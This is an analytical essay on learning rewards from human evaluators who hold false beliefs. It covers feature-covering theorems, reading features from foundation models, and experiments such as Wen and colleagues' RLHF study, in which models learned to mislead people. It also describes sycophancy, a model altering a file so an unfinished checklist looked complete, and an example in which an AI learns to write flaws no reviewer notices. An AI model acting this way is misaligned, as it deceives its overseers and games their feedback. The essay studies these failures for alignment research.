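Write the learner's own model with hats: its features have true strengths λ̂(s) and believed strengths ε̂(s), and its possible weightings form the set V̂. This model covers the evaluator's if, for every weighting w she might have, V̂ contains some ŵ such that, for every trajectory,

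ŵ·λ̂(s) = w·λ(s)

ŵ·ε̂(s) = w·ε(s)

In words, the learner's features can express any values she might have, and a single weighting reproduces both the true returns and her feedback.

A learner infers the true return function exactly if its model is complete and covers the true model (Theorem 3.2). Because the learner's model covers the true one, some weighting ŵ in it gives the right feedback and the right returns. The learner may find a different weighting that fits the feedback equally well. The difference between the two weightings then has no effect on any apparent return and, because the model is complete, no effect on any true return either, so the weighting it finds also gives the right returns.

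Covering requires the same weighting to express the human's true values and reproduce her feedback. In the stories example, the naive learner's belief model, in which believed strengths always equal true strengths, doesn't meet this requirement. It could express her true values, because it had the right four features, and it could reproduce her feedback on all four stories without any error. But it needed a different weighting for each, so it didn't cover her belief model. A good fit to the feedback therefore doesn't establish covering.

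A bad fit can rule out the naive learner's model. For a fifth story that scored 1 on humour and 0 on everything else, the naive learner would predict a rating of 1.6. If she rated it 2 instead, no weighting in the model would fit all five ratings.

### Translating one set of features into another

Covering is hard to check directly, since it involves every weighting the evaluator might have. Theorem 3.5 reduces it to a question about translation. Suppose a single matrix A turns the learner's feature strengths into the evaluator's, for the facts and for her beliefs alike:

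Aλ̂(s) = λ(s)

Aε̂(s) = ε(s)

A weighting w translates to ŵ = Aᵀw, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. If V̂ contains the translated weightings, the learner's model covers the human's.

Suppose the learner distinguishes two kinds of vulnerability. An injection flaw lets an outsider slip commands into a program's input, and a memory flaw lets the program write where it shouldn't. The evaluator lumps them together, so the translation is simply

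vulnerabilities = injection flaws + memory flaws

and her weight of −8 becomes −8 for each kind. The translation has to hold for her beliefs too. If she thinks a block probably has one vulnerability, the learner's model must divide that belief between the two kinds so that the total is right, although it makes no difference how.

The learner fits its own weights to the feedback and applies them to its own features. It never uses the translation A, so A only has to exist, and nobody has to find out which of the learner's features correspond to "vulnerability". This requires less than eliciting latent knowledge, where someone has to get the AI to report its knowledge in human terms.

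But A has to be linear, so it can't represent some ordinary concepts. Suppose the learner has one feature that is 1 if a text has a medical example and another that is 1 if it has a legal example, while the evaluator cares only about whether a text has both. A text with only a medical example has no value to her, so the medical weight must be 0. The legal weight must be 0 for the same reason, but then a text with both would also get a value of 0. The learner needs a separate feature for the combination, because no weighted sum of the two it has can represent it.

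### More features, more ambiguity

Each extra feature given to the learner makes the model more likely to cover the evaluator's features, but it also adds a weight that the learner has to infer from her feedback.

The split between injection and memory flaws already shows this. The test page had an injection flaw, which she noticed, and we can suppose that the image viewer had a memory flaw, which she didn't. With one feature for all vulnerabilities, the model was complete, and we inferred a value of −5 for the image viewer. With two features, her feedback determines the weight of injection flaws but doesn't constrain the weight of memory flaws at all, so the image viewer is now worth 3 plus an unknown number.

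The smaller model was right only because she dislikes both kinds equally. If a memory flaw bothered her much less, with a weight of −2, the image viewer would be worth 1, but the smaller model would still give −5 as the only possible value. The larger model covers her values in both cases but can't distinguish between them. Lang and Forré discuss this trade-off between covering and ambiguity, which seems to me the main obstacle to using the theory.

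A model that covers the evaluator's without being complete is still useful. The true return function is then among those that fit the feedback, and a designer can see which weights the feedback leaves undetermined. A cautious planner like those used in inverse reward design would avoid memory flaws, as long as its prior allowed that they might be harmful. With the smaller model, the planner would have no information that any weight was undetermined.

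The remaining option is to keep the features and shrink V̂, the set of possible weightings. If the designer assumes that injection and memory flaws have equal weights, the larger model becomes complete again, because every permitted change to the weights then changes the feedback.

Lang and Forré include an example based on symmetry, where some change to a situation makes no difference to its value. A household robot, for instance, might work in ten similar rooms, three of which have cameras that the evaluator can watch. If each room has its own feature counting the things broken there, her feedback determines three weights and leaves seven open. But if she doesn't care which room something breaks in, V̂ contains only weightings that treat all rooms alike. Three cameras are then more than enough to determine the single remaining weight, and the robot learns to be careful even in rooms she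 has never looked into.

If one of the seven unseen rooms contains her grandmother's china, the symmetry assumption is false and the model no longer covers her values. No feedback based on what the three cameras show would reveal this problem.

### Features from a foundation model

Someone still has to supply a list of features long enough to cover what people care about, along with each feature's true strength and the strength an evaluator believes it has. In what they call a preliminary proposal, Lang and Forré suggest getting all of this from a *foundation model*, a large neural network trained on broad data, such as a language model. When the network processes a text or a record of events, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its *activations*, which can serve as feature strengths. An adapted version of the network, whose activations mimic the evaluator's beliefs, would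 supply the believed strengths.

The learner fits one weight per activation to the evaluator's choices, using the adapted network's activations as ε̂(s):

P(s ≻ s′) = σ(β(ŵ·ε̂(s) − ŵ·ε̂(s′)))

It then applies the same weights to the activations λ̂(s) of the original network, which has processed the full trajectory, and trains the policy on ŵ·λ̂(s).

This proposal is close to current practice. As *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes, a reward model is typically a language model whose output layer has been replaced by one that produces a single number. An ordinary reward model uses the same activations to explain the evaluator's choices and to score new behaviour. The proposal changes only the first of these uses.

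The simplest kind of evaluator understands everything but sees only a log. In that case, one could give the network the log during fitting and the full record afterwards. This still requires care, because a capable network may infer more from the log than she does. For example, if only the network infers from the timestamps that an installation must have failed, its activations no longer match her beliefs.

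An evaluator who reads the code and misses the flaw is harder to imitate. One could instruct the network to read the code as she would, but it may still represent the flaw while imitating someone who misses it. There is also some reason for caution because the models that Harris and colleagues trained on descriptions of evaluators didn't always learn to follow those descriptions. One could instead train the network on people's own reports of what they believe, as Lang and colleagues suggest for the belief matrix. People can answer questions such as "Does this code have a vulnerability?" much more easily than questions about the probability of every trajectory.

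Training can also change how activations translate into human concepts, but this translation has to be the same for the original network and the adapted one. Suppose vulnerabilities raise activation 7 in the original network but activation 12 in the adapted one. In the original, activation 12 rises with the length of the code. If the learner gives activation 12 a large negative weight and applies that weight to the original network, it penalises long programs.

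### Are the features there, and are they linear?

A linear translation can only exist if what people care about corresponds to *directions* in the network's activations, that is, to weighted sums of them. Lang and Forré connect their proposal to *sparse autoencoders*, which are small networks that rewrite a list of activations x as a sum of a few directions from a much longer list:

x ≈ z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + z_M f_M

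Each f is a direction, ideally with a single recognisable meaning, and each z measures how strongly the corresponding direction is present. For any given input, most z values are zero.

This formula is a translation of the kind Theorem 3.5 requires. It turns a weighting w of the activations into a weighting of the new features, in which feature i has weight w·fᵢ. So if the activations cover the evaluator's values, the autoencoder's features do too, up to the approximation error, provided the approximation also works for the adapted network. The drawback is again that there are many more weights to determine, because there are many more features than activations.

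Modelling beliefs about features lets people inspect those features. A designer could look for the ones that respond to vulnerabilities, then either check whether the adapted network turns them down when the evaluator misses a flaw or turn them down by hand.

Two reward models from 2025 suggest that features of this kind carry a lot of information about preferences. *SparseRM* cites interpretability research in which features such as truthfulness often correspond to a few prominent linear directions. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find directions relevant to preferences, measures how far the activations point along each one, and trains a single layer on these measurements with limited preference data. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* builds an autoencoder into the reward model, so one can trace a score back to a few features.

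This supports the linear half of the proposal but doesn't test the half about beliefs. The second model uses ordinary preference data and the Bradley–Terry loss, and would attribute people's approval of a flawed image viewer to what the viewer contains. Features that predict approval are also not necessarily the ones people would care about if they understood more. For example, a direction for "sounds confident" might predict approval very well.

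Completeness is a separate problem. A layer with 4,000 activations has 4,000 weights, and feedback on fewer than 4,000 runs can't determine all of them without further assumptions. The feedback only needs to determine the combinations that affect true returns, but for each of those, the data must include runs in which the evaluator has relevant beliefs. If nobody notices a kind of flaw, we can't learn how much people would mind it, even with a better network.

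### A feature for the evaluator's opinion

A network trained on a great deal of human writing may also represent what people would think of a piece of code. The following calculation extends the coding example and isn't in Lang and Forré's paper. Give the learner a third feature, which is 1 if an unaided reader would notice a vulnerability:

| Block | True strengths (works, vulnerable, noticeable) | Believed strengths | Apparent return |
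|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 3 |
| Image viewer | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 3 |
| Test page | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | −8 |

The evaluator believes there is a vulnerability exactly when she notices one, so the last two features always occur together in her beliefs. Her feedback therefore determines only the sum of their weights, which is −8. If the whole −8 is assigned to the vulnerability, the image viewer is worth −5. If it is assigned to being noticeable, the image viewer is worth 3, and the AI learns to write flaws that nobody will spot. The test page was enough to make the two-feature model complete, but it doesn't help here.

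This ambiguity in the weights is another form of the distinction between the direct translator and the human simulator. Modelling the evaluator's beliefs perfectly doesn't remove it. To remove it, she has to judge something that she believes has one of the two features but not the other. For example, the designer could run a security scanner on the image viewer and show her the report. She then believes that the viewer has a vulnerability and that she would have missed it, so her believed strengths are 1, 1 and 0, and she values the viewer at −5. The vulnerability must therefore have a weight of −8, and being noticeable a weight of 0.

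Larger networks may both worsen the problem and strengthen the remedy. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* studies detectors that read a model's activations to tell truthful answers from deceptive ones, in model families ranging from 0.6 billion to 405 billion parameters. It points out that larger models' richer representations separate the two kinds of answer more cleanly, which makes the detectors stronger. But larger reward models could also better represent a fallible evaluator's blind spots. In the example, a larger network is more likely to have clear features for both "vulnerable" and "noticeable".

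## Experiments with language models and human evaluators

Most of the calculations so far concern evaluators whose beliefs were specified in advance. Experiments with real people need to test whether training on their limited judgement produces the predicted failures, and whether modelling their beliefs helps a learner infer what they want. The evidence on the first question is substantial but disputed, and there is very little on the second.

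In the oldest case, a simulated robot hand learned to only appear to grasp a ball, clearly because the evaluators falsely believed it was succeeding. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* explains that the researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the image as visual cues, which changed what the evaluators saw without changing the learner. This is an anecdote about one robot, and nobody measured the effect on people who judge language models until seven years later.

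### Convincing people without being right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) trained language models of about 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In the first, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and wrote an argument for its choice. In the second, it wrote Python programs for exercises with an average of 34 tests each.

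For the questions, the researchers used two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and the other came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on answers from competing models. For programming, there weren't enough human judgements to train on, so the researchers watched how people checked programs. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest official tests and 0 if it didn't. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, which was close to the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63) and higher than that between actual correctness and people's verdicts (0.49).

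Real people then judged outputs from before and after training for 250 questions per task, without knowing which were which. The 35 readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The 10 programmers, all students of computer science or electronic engineering, had ten minutes and could run the code.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
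|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy hardly moved. With the Chatbot Arena reward it fell by 1.8 points.

These figures are almost enough to calculate Ē⁺, the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, and Ē⁻, the share that are right but rejected, though Wen and colleagues don't do so. The error rate is Ē⁺ + Ē⁻, and approval minus accuracy is Ē⁺ − Ē⁻. With the Chatbot Arena reward, the error rate rose by 7.4 points and approval minus accuracy rose by 9.4 + 1.8 = 11.2 points, so Ē⁺ rose by 9.3 points and Ē⁻ fell by 1.9.

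The rise in Ē⁺ together with higher approval is deceptive inflation. Formally there is also overjustification, since Ē⁻ and accuracy both fell, but 1.8 points is four or five answers out of 250 and could easily be chance. In programming, assuming that accuracy stayed the same, Ē⁺ rose by about 14 points and Ē⁻ did not rise. With the task-specific reward, Ē⁺ rose by about 11 points and Ē⁻ by about 5. Those readers also became worse at recognising right answers, which neither deceptive inflation nor overjustification describes.

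The evaluators stated how confident they were that each output was correct, which gives evidence that they held false beliefs. They didn't become lazy either, since the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on actual correctness instead, its wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

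The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators stopped trying to follow the code and relied on their own tests, which the programs passed. In one pair, the evaluators easily found the error in a program that passed 58.3% of the official tests, but were misled by one that passed only 26.8%. They saw the whole program both times, so a belief about trajectories can't represent this kind of mistake, but a belief about features can.

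Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's activations. Earlier work had done this almost perfectly (99.3% on a scale where guessing scores 50%) for a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. The method did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' model. This result is discouraging for Lang and Forré's proposal to read a program's true features off a network's activations, although a small model that writes a faulty program may contain no information about the fault.

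### A reward model that never saw the story

The question-answering half of this experiment is weaker than it looks. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut each story to a few hundred tokens before giving it to the model. They asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to determine the answer. The reward model was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. So the language model usually didn't have enough information to work out the right answer, and the reward model didn't have enough to recognise it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models answered about 98% of the questions with the same letter, A or B.

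The researchers then repeated the experiment for the Chatbot Arena reward only. They used the full stories and a newer model that can read longer texts, and they let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned to do little better than guess. Its accuracy still didn't fall as the reward rose, so part of the original result must have depended on the older model or on how they prompted it.

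Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation. A model that is right 72% of the time may still give very persuasive answers when it is wrong, and nobody has checked whether people accept those wrong answers more often than they did before the model was trained.

The programming task had milder problems. The code cut off roughly a third of the exercises, and it limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense, unreadable code. In a longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Chandna and colleagues write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. So the programming result is the better evidence of the two, but it rests on only 10 evaluators. The error rate rose for 90% of them, but the p-value for the increase is 0.049, compared with 0.003 for each of the question-answering results.

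The longer version includes a reply from the original researchers. They point out that popular training software commonly cuts texts short, and say they withheld the story on purpose because real people with little time can't check a long article either. That is a fair description of the problem, but the readers in their experiment did have the passage. The reward model had less information than the people it stood in for, so the result probably exaggerates the effect of training on those people's own judgements. The result does fit one part of the theory, that an evaluator who sees only an argument can reward only how convincing it sounds, since accuracy returned once the reward model was shown more.

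### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case outside the laboratory began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' memory settings sometimes made the sycophancy worse. Before the release, some expert testers thought the new version felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test that tracked sycophancy. It decided to release the update because automated evaluations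 generally looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

So feedback from limited evaluators contributed to a bad result, but false beliefs are only a possible cause. Suppose the model flatters a user by telling her that her business plan is brilliant. If she believes this and clicks thumbs-up, she is rewarding what she mistakes for good advice, and a learner that knew her beliefs could correct for the mistake. But she may know it's flattery and enjoy it anyway. Her rating then accurately reflects what she liked, and correcting for her beliefs would change nothing.

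OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier account, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. This suggests another explanation, in which the user understands the answer but can't yet know how following it will turn out. Her mistake is then about the future, as in Marklund and Van Roy's model of partial trajectories. To tell these explanations apart, one would have to ask users what they think of the advice when they rate it and again some weeks later.

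Chandna and colleagues accept that production systems have learned to mislead people, but they attribute this to feedback from users. They consider user feedback importantly different from that of paid annotators, partly because annotators have no business plan at stake.

Models that misreport their own work are closer to the installation example. Lang and Forré cite a 2024 experiment in which a language model modified a file without its evaluator's knowledge, so that an incomplete checklist appeared complete. The model was certainly rewarded because of the evaluator's false belief. But the evaluator was simulated, and Wen and colleagues object that the researchers had built the rewards to be exploitable. The experiment shows that a model can learn this behaviour when the reward encourages it, but not how often ordinary training produces it.

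### Longer answers and overjustification

There is much less evidence of overjustification. The most suggestive case is a 2023 experiment by Singhal and colleagues, cited by Wen and colleagues, in which a language model trained on a reward model of Stack Exchange upvotes learned to write long answers of lower quality. This behavior resembles that of the assistant that installs NumPy with verbose output to prove it has done so.

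The resemblance may be superficial, though. Under the definition, the longer answers would have to reduce how much readers underrate the model's work, and to check this we'd need to know how much they underrated the short ones. The reward model may also have just learned to favour length because upvoted answers tend to be long. Wen and colleagues class this as a case that doesn't mislead people, because a reader can see that the answers have got worse.

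An experiment could distinguish overjustification from deceptive inflation by showing people the same correct answer in a short and a padded version, and giving them a way to find out later how good it was. If people underrate the short version and rate the padded one accurately, a model that makes its answers worse by padding them is overjustifying. If they rate the short version accurately and overrate the padded one, the padding produces deceptive inflation.

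The evidence is thin, probably in part because researchers look for wrong answers that people accept, which are more alarming than right answers that people reject. But Wen and colleagues' figures cover both kinds of mistake and also show little sign of overjustification.

### Whom evaluators believe, and when

A learner can correct for people's false beliefs only if it can predict them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) measured such beliefs directly in *Confirmation bias*. Each of their 192 participants answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants gave a probability for their answer, questioned a language model for as long as they liked, and then gave a new probability. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right. When asked directly,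 the model answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have reached by copying its answers. Where the model's original answer was wrong, people ended up with the right one in 72 of 192 cases, or 38%. Combined with the overall figure, this implies that they were right in about 82% of the cases where the model was right. They resisted wrong answers a little, as their log-odds moved towards the model's answer by 1.51 on average when it was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. Someone who started out undecided would therefore become 82% confident in the model's answer if it was right and 69% confident if it was wrong.

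Some of this resistance was luck, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people noticed that it contradicted itself or pieced the answer together from its replies to different questions.

Half the participants first read two arguments written by a language model, one for each option. Reading these reduced their movement towards the model's answer from 1.60 to 1.07 and helped them when that answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but the planned tests found no significant benefit. Their probabilities were also less accurate by a standard measure. Telling people that they could earn a £6 bonus for questioning strategies that helped an AI had no significant effect.

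People's mistakes follow a pattern because they lean towards whatever the AI claims. A learner that is given the AI's claim could therefore predict these mistakes better than one that treats them as noise. But how far people lean depends on something as minor as whether they read two short arguments first, so a belief model fitted to one interface may be wrong for another.

A second study by Recchia and colleagues casts some doubt on the idea of giving evaluators better observations. Participants read long answers by GPT-4 and could research them online. Afterwards they were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Extra research apparently doesn't amount to full observation, at least for people who start out inclined to believe the answer.

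Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, those who had exchanged more than one message with the model did worse. Participants working with the model may have succeeded by answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the rest, a strategy that stops working when the model knows everything they do.

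### What labellers expect the agent to do

The driving study by Dandekar and colleagues, in which people who had watched a car crash favoured more cautious driving, belongs to a larger argument about what labellers should assume. Their model of preferences is the regret model, except that it measures actions against π_belief, the policy that the labeller expects the agent to have after training, instead of against the best policy:

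P(s ≻ s′) = σ(β(Σₜ γᵗA(sₜ, aₜ) − Σₜ γᵗA(s′ₜ, a′ₜ)))

where A(s, a) is how much better it is to take action a in state s, and follow π_belief from then on, than to follow π_belief from the start.

Suppose an agent can take a safe path worth 0 points or a risky path to a junction, where the correct turn gains 1 point and the wrong one loses 1. A labeller who expects the agent to turn correctly 80% of the time values the risky path at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and prefers it. If the trained agent turns correctly only 40% of the time, the risky path is worth −0.2, and training on her preference has taught it to take the worse path, even though she saw everything in the clip and made no mistake about what it showed.

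Their theorem limits the damage. The ideal belief is one that leads to the best policy training can produce from the given clips. If the labeller's value for one action differs from the ideal by δ, then

J(π) ≥ J(π*) − δ/(1 − γ)

where π is the resulting policy and π* the one that the ideal belief would have produced. With γ at 0.9, an error of 1 point costs at most 10. The proof assumes clips of a single step, labellers who never choose at random, and a policy that obeys every preference.

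When the evaluator makes several errors at once, the paper puts the largest δ into the same formula. This seems too optimistic. If she underrates the best action by 1 and overrates another action in the same state by 1, training may choose the overrated action even if it is almost 2 points worse, so the safe version of the bound is twice as large.

In a simulation, Dandekar and colleagues trained agents on a 7 × 7 grid with a goal and two cliffs. The agents' movements contained a fixed amount of randomness, and the simulated labellers assumed an amount that could be wrong. These were the average returns:

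| Randomness the labeller assumed | Actual 0 | Actual 0.1 | Actual 0.3 | Actual 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The accurate assumption was best in three of the four columns. The exception was at a randomness of 0.1, where labellers who assumed a perfect agent did better than accurate ones. A smaller error also does not always do less harm. In the first column, assuming 0.5 did better than assuming 0.3.

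In the human study, 259 people each compared 15 pairs of clips. To pass the attention checks, they had to strongly prefer normal driving to both hitting a guardrail and running a red light, and 146 people passed. The researchers then removed a few of them at random to get three equal groups. The difference between the crash group and the good-driving group has a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This means that if we picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the chance that the one from the crash group leaned more towards caution would be 31 percentage points higher than the chance of the reverse.

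The researchers also asked what the car still needed to learn, and had GPT-4 rate the replies for safety. The crash group's replies scored lower, which Dandekar and colleagues take as evidence that the video changed beliefs about this particular car. That is plausible, but seeing a crash could also make people think more about danger in general, which alone would make them favour caution.

The study supports the claim that beliefs affect feedback, but it doesn't test whether a learner can use those beliefs to infer people's values, because nobody trained a reward model on the participants' answers. Dandekar and colleagues recommend changing the beliefs instead, by regularly showing labellers unselected examples of what the agent currently does. This would bring labellers closer to the evaluator who knows the policy, for whom average apparent return equals average true return. But it wouldn't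 help with hidden errors, because examples recorded in the same log would hide them too.

### Inferring false beliefs from play

The closest thing to a test of belief modelling with real people comes from a video game. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, studied people who have wrong ideas about what their actions do. They assume that a person chooses action a in state s with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where

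Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, V(s′) is the value she expects from s′ onward, and T is what she thinks her actions lead to. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning uses the real dynamics for T and solves for the rewards R. Reddy and colleagues first give people tasks with known rewards and solve for T, then use that T to solve for R in new tasks. This applies the procedure suggested earlier for measuring a belief matrix to beliefs about the controls.

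One task isn't enough to identify T. If the data only show someone trying to reach a single target, anything she did is consistent with her believing that every action led straight there. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different goals. They can also restrict T to outcomes that at least one real action could have caused.

In a simulated grid, a learner that assumed the simulated user understood the controls failed to find the right rewards. A second learner, which first learned the user's T, found them accurately. A third, which estimated the rewards and T together, did better than chance but much worse than the second, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

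In the human part of the study, twelve people played the spacecraft game Lunar Lander with nine possible landing sites. The program searched for physics settings under which their play would have made sense, and found that they played as though the game ran more slowly than it did. It then used this to work out where a player was trying to go at each moment, and fired the engines that would take the craft there under the game's actual physics.

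With this help, people landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. The craft also flew 30% slower, so some of the improvement may have come from the game becoming easier for anyone. But the program inferred only the next position a player wanted, not a reward function, and nobody independently recorded what the players believed. Reddy and colleagues tested reward inference only in simulation.

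### The missing test

Nobody seems to have published a test of belief-aware reward learning in which people compare a language model's outputs, a learner corrects for their beliefs, and researchers check the result against what those people want once fully informed. Lang and colleagues simulated their evaluators. Lang and Forré call their work theoretical and concede that we can't realistically model people's beliefs precisely.

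Wen and colleagues' programming exercises would be a poor choice for such a test because a belief-aware learner has to know what each program does. If it can run all the official tests, it can reward correctness directly, without human feedback. In an informative task, researchers could check the facts but would need human feedback to learn the person's values. They might use scripts that tidy up a person's files. A machine can measure how fast a script runs, how readable its log is and whether it keeps a backup, but only the person can say how much speed she would give up for a backup.

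People would compare these scripts under a time limit that makes them miss some properties. In some scripts, the lack of a backup would have to be obvious to everyone, because otherwise the comparisons would contain no information about how much people mind it. The researchers would also need to measure beliefs separately. They could ask a second group what they thought each script did, so that the questions wouldn't alert the first group. Later, the first group would compare new pairs with a full report on each script, and the researchers would judge every learner against these informed choices.

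Adding two learners to the comparison between a belief-aware learner and a naive one would make the result much easier to interpret. One would receive the same belief measurements, randomly reassigned to the wrong scripts. If it did as well as the belief-aware learner, the improvement would have nothing to do with beliefs. The other would receive no belief measurements but more comparisons with full reports, using the same number of paid hours. If it did better than the belief-aware learner, the money would be better spent on showing people what happened than on correcting for their beliefs.

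The test would then have to continue through training, since a belief model that works for the first scripts may fail for later ones. Wen and colleagues' figures give an idea of how far beliefs can shift. A model of the evaluators fitted before training might have correctly predicted that they would accept 29.6% of wrong programs, but after training they accepted 47.9%. The researchers would need to measure beliefs again after training and check whether the predictions still held. If the learner had gone wrong, this would also help them tell whether the belief model or the choice formula caused the error.

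The final question would be whether informed people prefer the scripts of the model trained with the correction to those of the model trained without it. An 80% chance of detecting a preference would take about 200 independent comparisons if they choose the first model's scripts 60% of the time, and about 780 if they choose them 55% of the time. Comparisons by the same person aren't independent, so the experiment would need more than that. It would still be feasible, given that Wen and colleagues' human evaluation took 150 hours.
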